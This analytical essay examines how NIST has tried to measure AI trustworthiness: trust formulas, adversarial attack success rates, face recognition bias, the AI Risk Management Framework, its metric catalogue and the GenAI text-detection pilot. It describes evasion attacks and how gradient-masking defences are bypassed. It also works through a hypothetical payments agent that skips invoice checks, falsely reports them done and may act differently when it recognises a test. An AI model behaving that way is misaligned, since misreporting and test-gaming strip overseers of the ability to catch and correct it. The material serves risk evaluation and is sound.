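The doctor's ratings add up to 65, so accuracy has a weight of 9/65, or 0.138. (Stanton and Jensen give 0.12, an arithmetic slip.) Its sufficiency is 0.90/10, or 0.09, and it contributes 0.138 × 0.09, or about 0.012, to perceived technical trustworthiness. For the student, the weight is 9/44 and the sufficiency is 0.90/2, so accuracy contributes 0.092. The same 90% accuracy therefore counts for more than seven times as much in the music system.

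Stanton and Jensen calculated only the contribution of accuracy. Adding up all nine characteristics gives 0.074 for the diagnosis system and 0.288 for the music system. They gave no numbers for the users' trust potential or for user experience. If these were 0.8 and 0.9 in both cases, trust would be 0.05 for the doctor and 0.21 for the student.

People reasonably demand more of a system when the stakes are high, but the formula has odd consequences. Before the division by risk, the diagnosis system has the better weighted average, 0.74 against 0.58. At a risk of 10, even a flawless system could not score above 0.1, because the weights add up to 1 and no measured value can exceed 100%. A perfect diagnosis system would thus earn less trust than a music service that scores zero for objectivity, accountability and privacy. The division also treats a risk rated 10 as exactly five times as great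 as one rated 2. If the student rated the music system's risk at 4 instead of 2, its score would halve.

Adding up the characteristics also lets strengths make up for any weakness. The doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating and the system scores zero on it, yet raising that score to 100% would lift the total only from 0.074 to 0.089. Many doctors would presumably refuse to use a system that nobody was accountable for.

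The equation was more a plan for research than a measuring tool. Stanton and Jensen described it as illustrative and warned against reading trust as a literal probability. They listed seven open research questions, including how to rate risk and what scale to use for sufficiency. In a press release (NIST, 2021), Stanton said the model was based on other people's research and asked for ideas on how to validate it experimentally.

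It also relied on measures that did not yet exist. Stanton and Jensen expected the measured values to come from standards that other groups at NIST were developing. But nobody had defined what it means for a system to be 75% explainable, and the report that Phillips and colleagues finished six months later did not define this either.

In *AI User Trust Comments* (2021), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked NIST to distinguish the nine terms from one another. It noted that the draft's table of contents listed a table of definitions that was missing from the draft. Without those definitions, a doctor who takes "accuracy" and "reliability" to mean the same thing and rates both at 9 would give that one quality 18 of the 65 points.

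NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 and named no replacement. It published its AI Risk Management Framework the same month. NIST keeps the project's web page for historical purposes.

A user's trust is different from the system's trustworthiness. Stanton and Jensen wrote that a system's actual qualities affect trust only as far as the user perceives them. In their equation, a better interface that raised the user experience score from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase trust by half without making the system any safer. Trust itself is not especially hard to measure. Stanton and Jensen recount experiments from the 1990s and later in which people operating automated equipment could report how much they trusted it, and their answers correlated with how much they used it. For safety, it is more useful to know whether people trust a system when they should. One could compare how often doctors follow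 a diagnostic system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong, but this requires knowing the correct diagnosis.

Some speakers at the workshop doubted that trust could rest on measuring the system alone. Heller said that the easiest way to assess trustworthiness is to ask people, but that it is difficult to know which people to ask. Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University argued that trust is not a built-in property of a technical object. His example was software that marks school essays, where trust matters most when somebody disputes a mark. Whether the student is treated fairly then depends on the teachers and the appeals process as well as the software. Aleksander Madry of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that patients trust doctors partly because there are ways to report errors and malpractice, and suggested something similar for AI. This is an alternative to NIST's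 premise, because a reporting system can work without anyone having measured trustworthiness first, although it does need people to notice the errors.

### Why a low attack success rate proves little

Security had a more settled vocabulary, at least in the academic literature. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) drew on more than a dozen surveys to organise the field into attacks, defences and consequences. It defined robustness as a model's ability to keep performing correctly and reliably under different conditions, including when somebody manipulates the data.

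In a poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts the training data or the learning process. Once the model is in use, the attacker can try an evasion attack, which alters an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it, or an oracle attack, which uses the model's answers to learn about the model or its training data. The taxonomy also covers how much the attacker knows, from "white box" attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black box" attacks, where the attacker knows only some of its inputs and outputs. Attacks may cause wrong outputs, loss of service or leaks of confidential information.

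With such a vocabulary, two laboratories can tell whether they have tested the same kind of attack. But Tabassi and colleagues said they did not try to quantify the likelihood or consequences of attacks, and they did not define an attack success rate.

That rate is nonetheless simple to compute. In an evasion attack on an image classifier $f$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ that makes the model's error, or loss $L$, as large as possible:

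$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le b} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

The limit $b$ keeps the change small enough that a person might not notice it. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known shortcut, calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss. The tester runs the attack on, say, 1,000 pictures of stop signs that the model classifies correctly, and counts how many the model now gets wrong. If 50 attacks succeed, the success rate is 5%. Scoring the results requires no difficult judgement, because everyone agrees that the pictures show stop signs. The tester can also raise $b$ and plot how performance declines as the attacks get stronger. Tabassi and colleagues list this plot as a "security evaluation curve".

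But the 5% covers only one attack. Suppose a slower method that changes the picture in many small steps fools the model on 300 of the same pictures, including the original 50, and a third attack fools it on another 100. The share of pictures on which at least one attack succeeds is now 40%. Further attacks can raise this figure but never lower it, so the measured rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability. Running the first attack on a million pictures would give a very precise estimate of its success rate on similar pictures, but no information about attacks that nobody tried.

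Some defences even make the measured rate misleading. In gradient masking, the developer trains the model so that small changes to the input have little effect on its output. Attacks that follow the model's gradient, such as the fast gradient sign method, then mostly fail. But Tabassi and colleagues explain that an attacker can collect the model's outputs for many inputs and use them to train a substitute model without the defence. Pictures that fool the substitute often fool the original too, so a tester who tried only attacks that follow the original model's gradient would wrongly report that the defence worked.

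Measurement is difficult when an attacker picks the inputs. Rare failures have little effect on the average in an ordinary accuracy test, which is reasonable if they are also rare in use. But an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly.

A mathematical guarantee can cover untried attacks, though only for a narrowly defined property. Tabassi and colleagues include differential privacy among the defences. In its standard form, a randomised training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set of outcomes $S$,

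$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, including a person's record can make any outcome at most 10.5% more likely. This limits what anyone can learn about that record from the model, whatever method they use. The added randomness makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the guarantee doesn't protect against someone fooling the model with an altered stop sign.

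To show the workshop why privacy needed attention, Ilya Mironov of Facebook described attacks that extracted sensitive text from the training data of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The text included names and addresses, and much of it had appeared only once in the training data. He then discussed how differential privacy could help.

In *Comments on NIST IR 8269*, April Galyardt, Nathan VanHoudnos and a colleague at the Software Engineering Institute pointed out that the taxonomy concentrated on supervised learning and classification, and urged NIST to take a broader view. Tabassi and colleagues had themselves remarked that most research in the field was about such systems, typically image classifiers.

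NIST never finalised the 2019 draft. Oprea and Vassilev's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) replaced it as a new draft, NIST AI 100-2, which NIST later published in final form. The current edition, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), treats predictive and generative AI separately. Despite further work on defences, the published report stated that those available lacked robust assurances that they fully mitigated the risks, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts.

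### Bias in algorithms and in institutions

NIST's strongest measurements from this period are of face recognition. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were US government photographs from police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visas and border crossings.

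A face recognition algorithm compares two photographs and scores how similar the faces are. If the score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen, the system treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact, so the test had the kind of ground truth that explanation and trust lack.

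False positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people from Eastern Europe. In the mugshots, they were most common for American Indians. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

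Some algorithms did not fit the pattern. Several developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the difference depends partly on the faces in the training data. A few algorithms that search a database for a face had no detectable difference in false positives. Grother and colleagues therefore declined to average across algorithms, which they said would be like averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. They told owners to know the algorithm they use.

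The way a tester sets the threshold can completely hide a difference between groups. Suppose that at a certain threshold an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people in group A and 1 in 1,000 in group B. If a researcher chose a separate threshold for each group so that both had the same rate of wrong matches (false positives), and then compared only the false negatives, the hundredfold difference would disappear from the results. An airport gate with one threshold for everybody would still produce it. Grother and colleagues say that most academic studies had made this mistake.

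Test conditions also affected which groups had more false negatives. False negatives were least common for Black people in the mugshots, but in the lower-quality border pictures they were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Testers using different collections could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about who was at a disadvantage.

Even this test involved constructs, because only the mugshots came with information on race. For the other three collections, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a stand-in for race, which is reasonable for the 24 countries they included because these have relatively little long-distance immigration. They did not try to explain the differences, and they did not test images from the internet or video surveillance.

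The measurements did not establish how much the differences mattered. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, concluded that the technology worked far better across racial groups than widely reported, and complained of misleading conclusions from the study. Grother and colleagues had found differences in most of the algorithms. Both can be true, because one rate can be 100 times another while both are low, as with the 0.001% and 0.1% in the example above. Whether the ratio or the rates themselves matter more depends on the use. A false positive on a phone lets a stranger unlock it, while one in a search for a suspect may lead to a false accusation. With enough searches, even a low rate will produce some false positives. Grother and colleagues noted that nobody had ever formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in any biometric application.

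Publishing a measure can still change what developers do. Grother and colleagues thought developers entered NIST's tests mainly to reduce their overall false negative rates. NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates across groups.

At the workshop, Wortman Vaughan described interviews with 35 practitioners at ten technology companies, which suggested that numerical measures of fairness fit only some systems. Academic research on fairness mostly dealt with yes-or-no classification and took the data as given, while practitioners had a much wider range of problems. She and her colleagues were piloting a checklist instead of a numerical measure, modelled on those in medicine and aviation.

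NIST took a similarly broad view a year later in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Reva Schwartz and five co-authors. They start from the statistical definition of bias as systematic error, such as a balance that always reads 5 milligrams heavy. The face recognition study measured bias in much the same sense. But they say this definition does not cover the full range of risks. NIST explained in its announcement of the report that a fuller account must also include human bias and systemic bias, which comes from how institutions operate.

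Police use of face recognition shows the difference. When investigators search for a suspect, they often set the threshold to zero, so the algorithm returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, for a person to look through. The algorithm's false positive rate is meaningless here, because every search for someone who isn't in the database produces 50 wrong candidates. The result depends on the reviewer's judgement. Grother and colleagues cited evidence that reviewers' accuracy varies with their own race and sex and with those of the people in the photographs, but they left this stage out of their study. There may be systemic bias as well. If the police run most of their searches on people from one neighbourhood, its residents will bear most of the false accusations even if the algorithm and the reviewers are equally accurate for all faces.

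Neither kind of bias has an agreed measure comparable to a false positive rate. Apostol Vassilev, one of Schwartz's co-authors, told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that it was "an open question" whether the biases of a person and an AI system working together reduce or amplify each other. He added that people nevertheless assume a human in the process will make the problems go away. Researchers could study the interaction by having the same people make decisions with and without the system. Systemic bias is harder to test because a laboratory can't easily reproduce a police force or a housing market.

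Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, objected to the definition of "societal bias" in a public comment on a NIST draft. The draft had taken the definition from a social psychology textbook, which described societal bias as a by-product of human cognition. Zajko said that sociologists understood the idea differently. The choice of definition affects what one would measure, because a psychologist would test individuals, while a sociologist would look at what institutions do. The final report by Schwartz and colleagues is still in force, alongside the series of AI publications that NIST began in January 2023.

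By 2022, NIST's work on the four subjects had reached this point:

| Property | Definition | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Reasons that the audience understands and that reflect how the system works, within its knowledge limits | How well people predict the system's outputs; how outputs change when testers remove supposedly important inputs | Scores do not carry over to other audiences; no measure for knowledge limits |
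| User trust | The user's readiness to trust AI, combined with how trustworthy the system seems in context | Questionnaires and observed use; an untested equation | No agreed scale for risk or sufficiency; trust may not match trustworthiness |
| Resistance to attack | Correct and reliable performance despite manipulation | Attack success rate | Says nothing about untried attacks |
| Bias | Systematic error, together with human and systemic bias | False positive and false negative rates for each group | No agreed tolerance; no comparable rate for human or systemic bias |

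## What does NIST's risk framework do with risks that cannot be measured?

On 26 January 2023, with most of these gaps still open, NIST published the framework that Congress had ordered, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. The AI RMF is voluntary guidance for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. It defines risk as a composite of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences, which organisations often combine by multiplying them. For example, if a payment system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fraud that costs $1 million, the expected loss is $1,000 a year. An organisation can't calculate this figure without an estimate of the probability.

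NIST names seven trustworthiness characteristics. A trustworthy system is:

- Valid and reliable: it meets the requirements of its intended use, and keeps performing as required without failure.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it resists attacks and unexpected events, or degrades gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and can hold someone responsible for the results.
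- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it works and what its outputs mean.
- Privacy-enhanced: it helps to protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". In Stanton and Jensen's equation, by contrast, a system with no accountability could make up for it with other characteristics. NIST gives no formula for combining the characteristics. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. It also acknowledges that measurement can show the extent of a trade-off, for example between privacy and accuracy, without showing how to resolve it.

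### Seventy-two outcomes, and seven obstacles

The framework's core lists 72 outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped under four functions. For example, an employer might want a model to screen job applicants. Under Govern (19 outcomes), it makes particular people responsible for the model's risks. Under Map (18), it records what the model is for and whom it could harm. Under Measure (22), it tests the model, for instance by comparing selection rates between groups. Under Manage (13), it decides whether to use the model, fix it or drop it. Govern applies throughout, and NIST expects most organisations to start with Map and repeat the process as things change.

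Of the framework's functions, Measure has the most outcomes, and 13 of its 22 are about evaluating systems for the trustworthiness characteristics. NIST wants organisations to test systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, to state the uncertainty of the results, and to involve assessors who did not build the system. NIST's later ARIA programme, which tests AI applications with human users, is an attempt to carry out this function. The framework itself had not been tested this way, and NIST left for future work the question of how to measure whether it makes systems more trustworthy.

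NIST described seven obstacles to measuring risk. A company that builds on another developer's model may not know how the developer measured its risks, and the two may use different metrics. New risks can emerge after the testers have decided what to test. A measurement early in development may differ from a later one, and laboratory results may differ from what happens in ordinary use. Some systems are too opaque for testers to understand. A human baseline is hard to establish, because AI systems do different tasks from people and do shared tasks differently. Experts also do not agree on robust and verifiable metrics, and NIST warned that existing metrics can be too simple, can miss differences between affected groups, and can be gamed.

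NIST added that an inability to measure AI risks does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". A developer therefore can't argue that its model is safe because no test has found a problem, and the lack of an adequate test doesn't show that the model is dangerous. The developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and releasing it means acting as though the risk is low enough.

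### A written record in place of a measurement

MEASURE 1.1 is the outcome that deals most directly with risks that cannot be measured. An organisation that follows it selects metrics for the risks it identified under Map, starting with the most significant. It then documents any risk or trustworthiness characteristic that it "will not – or cannot –" measure. The actions suggested in *Measure*, a chapter of NIST's online Playbook for the framework, include recording why the organisation did not measure a risk and listing the metrics it considered but did not use.

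Starting with the most significant risks is sensible, since an organisation might otherwise measure whatever was easiest. But MEASURE 1.1 allows a company to document a risk it "will not" measure in the same way as one it "cannot" measure. A written record is enough whether a test is too expensive or does not exist, and NIST does not require anyone outside the company to accept the justification. MEASURE 1.1 also covers only the risks that the organisation identified under Map, so a risk nobody thought of will not even be listed as unmeasured.

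Under a second outcome, MEASURE 3.2, the organisation considers ways to track risks that are difficult to assess with current techniques. According to a copy of the Playbook on myctrl.tools, these can include bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), research with users and some form of recourse for people affected by faulty outputs. The Playbook also suggests documenting the rate and severity of difficult-to-measure risks when deciding which new measurement approaches to prioritise. This is somewhat circular, because a company that knew the rate would already have much of the measurement it needs.

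### A model that might deceive its operators

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has to check each invoice against the order before paying, and the company worries that the agent might sometimes skip the check and report that it did it.

Under Map, the company records the likelihood and magnitude of the harm (MAP 5.1). It can draw on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. The magnitude is fairly easy to estimate, but the likelihood is much harder because incident reports cover only the deceptions that somebody discovered. Suppose the worst case is a loss of $20 million, and the company's experts put its chance anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 a year. The expected loss is then between $20 and $200,000 a year. A company willing to accept $10,000 a year can't tell whether the risk is trivial or 20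 times too high.

Under Measure, the company could stage 500 invoices on which an honest report would make the agent look bad, and count the false reports. If there were none, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.6%. This would hold only if the staged invoices resembled real ones and the agent behaved the same way during the test, which a capable model might not do if it recognised the test. The test would not measure how often the agent lies at work, and under MEASURE 1.1 the company would have to record this. It could then track the risk through complaints from suppliers, for example, although an overpaid supplier might not complain.

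MEASURE 2.6 calls for the system to be "demonstrated to be safe", with any remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance. On a strict reading, the company has the burden of proof and could not deploy the agent while the likelihood of harm is so uncertain. In practice, this would do little to stop the company, because it sets its own tolerance and NIST allows organisations to choose which parts of the framework to apply.

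Under the Manage function, the company must therefore decide whether the project should proceed (MANAGE 1.1). It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk (MANAGE 1.3). For example, it might require a person to approve large payments, buy insurance, or keep the agent away from payments. It also documents the risks that remain for the people who buy or use the system (MANAGE 1.4) and maintains a way to switch the agent off if it departs from its intended use (MANAGE 2.4). But an off switch helps only if the operators notice the problem, and they would not notice it if the agent successfully deceived them.

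Deception may also get too little attention at this stage. Under MANAGE 1.2, organisations prioritise risks by their impact, likelihood and the "available resources or methods". A risk with an unknown likelihood and no good method of treatment could easily be ranked below a smaller risk that the organisation knows how to treat.

NIST has a stronger rule for extreme cases. If a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when "catastrophic risks are present", the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them. NIST does not explain whether a catastrophic risk counts as present when it is plausible but nobody can measure it. This omission matters much more for a frontier model than for a payments agent. A cautious developer could read the rule as a reason to wait for better tests, while a less cautious one could argue that nobody had shown the risk to be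 present.

The deception case thus ends with a documented decision by executives, whom NIST makes responsible for decisions about risk (GOVERN 2.3). This is reasonable, because the company can limit the damage by requiring human approval of large payments, even if it doesn't know how often the agent deceives its operators. But it also means that the framework doesn't rest on measurement alone. For the hardest risks, it relies on the judgement and good faith of the organisation that wants to deploy the system.

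### The profile for generative AI

NIST expected organisations to adapt the framework to particular settings through "profiles", and published one for generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. According to NIST's main web page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the profile can help organisations identify the distinctive risks of generative AI and proposes actions to manage them. An online summary, *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, reports that the profile covers 12 risks and suggests more than 200 actions. The risks include easier cyberattacks, misinformation and disinformation, hate speech, and "confabulation", the production of inaccurate or misleading outputs.

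This gave organisations a more specific starting list for Map, so they were less likely to overlook a known risk. It helps less with deception. A false report from the payments agent would qualify as a misleading output, and testers can count such outputs wherever they know the right answer. But they could not tell from the count whether the agent makes random mistakes or misreports only when it has something to hide, and the company would need different safeguards for each.

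NIST still listed the profile on the framework's web page in June 2026, although President Trump had rescinded the order that called for it. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

### What the catalogue of measures contains

The AI RMF tells organisations to choose metrics without supplying them. To help with the choice, NIST runs an online catalogue called the Metrology Center. Each entry is either a metric, meaning a quantity such as an error rate, or a measurement method, meaning a procedure such as a benchmark, a questionnaire or a simulated attack. On 25 November 2026 the catalogue had 146 entries, of which 82 were metrics and 64 were methods. NIST labels them by characteristic, and an entry can have several labels:

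| Characteristic | Metrics | Methods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| Secure and resilient | 26 | 22 | 48 |
| Accurate and bias-managed | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Explainable and interpretable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Fair | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| Privacy-enhanced | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Safe | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Accountable and transparent | 8 | 11 | 19 |

The catalogue has eight labels for the framework's seven characteristics because it replaces "fair, with harmful bias managed" with "fair" and "accurate and bias-managed". NIST doesn't explain the change. Seven general methods, such as user surveys and field pilots, have all eight labels, which makes the smaller categories look better covered than they are.

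The totals also don't show what the entries measure. All eight metrics for accountability and transparency measure agreement between annotators, the people who label data, such as whether two of them gave the same picture the same label. A system could score perfectly on all eight without anyone answering for the harm it does. Five of the eight safety metrics count how often a model refuses requests or complies with them. The AI RMF defines safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment, and a refusal rate measures only a small part of that. Both cases raise doubts about construct validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure.

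Three entries show how much the catalogue varies. "Demographic parity" is a fairness metric with an exact formula:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model gives a favourable decision, and $A$ is the person's group. The entry mentions a common threshold of 0.8 for the ratio of the two rates, known as the four-fifths rule. The hiring model that picked exactly the qualified applicants has a ratio of 40% to 60%, or 0.67, so it fails. It gets a perfect score on another metric in the catalogue, "equal opportunity", which compares selection rates among qualified people only. NIST defines the metrics precisely but leaves the choice between them to the user, so an employer could look up both and report whichever was more flattering.

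"Attack success rate (AI security)" is the percentage of generated adversarial inputs that a model misclassifies. The definition does not specify the attack, its strength or the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of succeeding at least once. Two laboratories could therefore follow the definition and still publish very different figures for the same model. The entry also assumes that the model is a classifier. For chatbots, the catalogue has a separate "jailbreak success rate", the percentage of adversarial prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

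"Agent / tool abuse testing" has no formula. It tests whether a system misuses the tools connected to it, for example by choosing an unsafe tool or attempting an unauthorised action. A tester might give the payments agent a forged invoice and see whether it pays without approval. The entry lists nine software tools and four references, but the tester has to invent the scenarios and decide what counts as abuse. This is probably the most relevant of the three for a frontier model that acts on its own. It is also the furthest from measurement in the metrologist's sense, since it has no defined measurand and no unit.

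The catalogue has large gaps for frontier risks. It has no specific entry for measuring whether a model deliberately underperforms on tests, recognises that it is being tested, or can copy itself to other computers. It also has no specific entry for uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, although the general entry on experiments with human subjects could cover them. The entries closest to a measure of deception are a "truthfulness score" and the "falsification rate", the percentage of interactions in which a model falsified information to achieve a goal. The catalogue does list WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and a method for testing whether a model will write malicious code.

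A gap in the catalogue may mean only that nobody has submitted an entry. Anyone with a free GitHub account can propose a metric or method in about half an hour, and reviewers discuss the proposal in public. This openness may help the catalogue keep up with research, but it also limits how far readers can rely on a listing. NIST states that inclusion is not endorsement, validation or a judgement that a measure is suitable, and it offers the information without warranty of accuracy. The entries have no field for measurement uncertainty or for evidence that a measure is valid. The format also has no place for an important property that nobody can yet measure. An organisation that searches the catalogue for ways to measure deception will find two metrics and no indication of how much of the problem they leave out.

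### The order to revise the framework

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", as quoted in a slide presentation by NIST (2026). That presentation, from March 2026, included the revised framework among the work still ahead. In late August, notices on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), an online excerpt from the framework, and on its Playbook page still described the update as unfinished. There was no news of a release by early December 2026, so version 1.0 remained current.

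The instruction only partly matches the framework's existing text. The tables of 72 outcomes mention neither misinformation nor climate change. Misinformation is listed as a risk in the generative AI profile, but the instruction does not name that profile. The closest match to climate change is MEASURE 2.12, under which organisations assess the environmental impact of training and managing AI models. Diversity, equity and inclusion appear by name in GOVERN 3, which concerns the people who manage AI risks. NIST argued that diverse teams bring hidden assumptions into the open and notice more risks. If so, deleting the references to diversity could affect which risks an organisation identifies under Map, and therefore which ones it measures.

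It is less clear what will happen to fairness. The 2020 Act also includes fairness, and the Action Plan did not change the Act, so NIST probably can't drop it entirely. NIST could still define fairness more narrowly.

Ease of measurement does not determine what stays in a framework, as environmental impact shows. A developer can read the electricity used to train a model from a meter, so it is one of the simplest quantities in the document to measure, and it did not become harder to measure in 2025. The original list was a choice too, made under a different administration. The Action Plan also told NIST to evaluate Chinese frontier models for censorship and for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points". Such alignment is a construct, like fairness, and someone has to decide what counts as a talking point before anyone can measure it. The decision to measure a property is partly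 political, although technical work can show how well NIST can measure it.

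## What happens when generative models are tested by open competition?

NIST chooses the metrics in its competitions, unlike in the AI RMF, and it also chooses the task and the data. In April 2024 it opened a competition for generative AI, using the common-task format it had developed for speech and search. Generative models are awkward to score this way because a request to write something has no single right answer. NIST's GenAI programme avoided this problem by asking whether a person or a machine had written a text, which NIST knew for every text in the test.

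### How the GenAI pilot worked

*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (NIST AI 700-1; Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of team. Generator teams received a set of topics, each with about 25 relevant news articles. For each topic, their systems had to write, without human help, a summary of at most 250 words that read as if a person had written it. Detector teams, which NIST calls discriminators, received a mixture of human and machine summaries without the articles. Their systems scored each summary from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that a machine was more likely to have written it.

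NIST started the competition by producing baseline summaries with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The detectors scored these in their first round while the generator teams wrote their own summaries. NIST gave the detectors those summaries in the second round and the generators' next attempts in the third.

| Detector round | Human summaries | Machine summaries | New material from generator teams | Detector teams | Detector submissions |
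|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 64 | None (NIST's baselines only) | 11 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 430 | 27 submissions from 6 teams | 8 | 137 |
| 3 | 180 | 1,503 | 21 submissions from 3 teams | 6 | 161 |

People from 83 organisations registered for NIST's GenAI text-to-text pilot, but only 14 organisations took part, according to the slide presentation *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results* (Lee and Iyer, 2025). Lee and Iyer wanted more developers of leading models to join. The last round had 161 submissions, including one that NIST made with a baseline detector.

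### Two scores that can disagree

NIST's main metric for detectors is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of machine texts a detector catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags, as the user lowers the threshold for flagging a text. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

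The Brier score measures how far the detector's scores are from the truth, which is 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. Iyer and colleagues calculate it separately for the $n_1$ machine texts, with scores $p_i$, and the $n_0$ human texts, with scores $q_j$:

$$\text{BrierT} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}(1-p_i)^2, \qquad \text{BrierN} = \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0} q_j^2$$

The overall Brier score is the average of the two, and lower is better. Suppose three detectors each score two machine texts and two human ones:

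| Detector | Machine texts | Human texts | AUC | BrierT | BrierN | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.085 | 0.250 | 0.168 |
| B | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.000 | 0.466 |
| C | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Detector A puts three of the four machine-human pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 0.75. Detector B has a perfect AUC because both machine texts score above both human ones. But all its scores are close to zero, so anyone who read them as probabilities would conclude that people wrote all four texts. Its Brier score is worse than detector C's, which gives every text 0.5 and so provides no information.

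Detector B is still more useful than detector C, because its developer could fix it by moving the threshold to 0.025. Nothing could be done with detector C's scores. A high AUC with a poor Brier score therefore means the detector can tell the texts apart but its scores need rescaling.

Iyer and colleagues also chose to give machine and human texts equal weight because the true proportions are seldom known, but those proportions matter a lot to users. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine texts and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and a teacher runs it on 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by machines. It will flag 45 machine essays and 95 human ones, so about two thirds of the flagged essays will be students' own work.

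### What the detectors achieved

In the first round, AUCs against both baselines ranged from about 0.4 to 1. One university team submitted detectors at both extremes. Its best had an AUC of 0.996 against GPT-3.5 and 1.000 against GPT-4, with low Brier scores. Another gave practically every text a score of zero, giving it a BrierT of 1.00 against GPT-3.5. Its AUC was only 0.48, so unlike detector B, it did not rank the texts usefully either.

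Iyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how well the detectors did against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is weak evidence that the two models were equally hard to detect, because the 50 submissions came from only 11 teams and GPT-3.5 covered just six of the ten topics. It couldn't take in enough text for the other four.

The detectors did better in later rounds. Lee and Iyer count a win for a detector when its AUC against a generator is above 0.5 and its BrierT is below 0.25. By this definition, detectors won 52% of the contests in the first round, 56% in the second and 76% in the third.

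The definition is generous because it leaves out BrierN. A detector that gave every machine text 0.95 and every human text 0.90 would beat every generator, although a user with a threshold of 0.5 would classify every human text as machine-written. Lee and Iyer report a similar case in the pilot, where one submission gave every text a score of 1. They say such submissions will have to be removed before anyone draws conclusions.

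Other things could also have raised the win rate. Five of the 11 detector teams had dropped out by the third round, and a single team made 92 of that round's 161 submissions, so the pooled result depends heavily on that team. Teams also saw a score for each submission and could adjust their systems, and the later test sets included texts from the earlier ones. Iyer and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that detectors generally improved, but note that the test sets differed. Detectors probably did improve in general, but the rise of 24 percentage points is not a good estimate of how much.

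### A scale that moves with the opponents

The clearest success in the third round was a detector from a company that submitted only one. It distinguished machine text from human text almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.997 against at least 26 of the roughly 50 generator submissions, including GPT-4. Another company's detector had an AUC of 0.46 against the same GPT-4 summaries, slightly worse than chance.

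A generator's score in this competition depends on which detectors it faces. Suppose detectors average an AUC of 0.6 against a generator one year, and better detectors average 0.9 the next. The generator will seem much easier to recognise, even though its text has not changed. NIST intended one side to build generators that lower the detectors' AUC and the other to build detectors that raise it. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it does not provide a fixed scale for how convincing a text is. However, NIST kept its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries in all three test sets, so researchers could use them as a fixed reference for comparing detectors across rounds.

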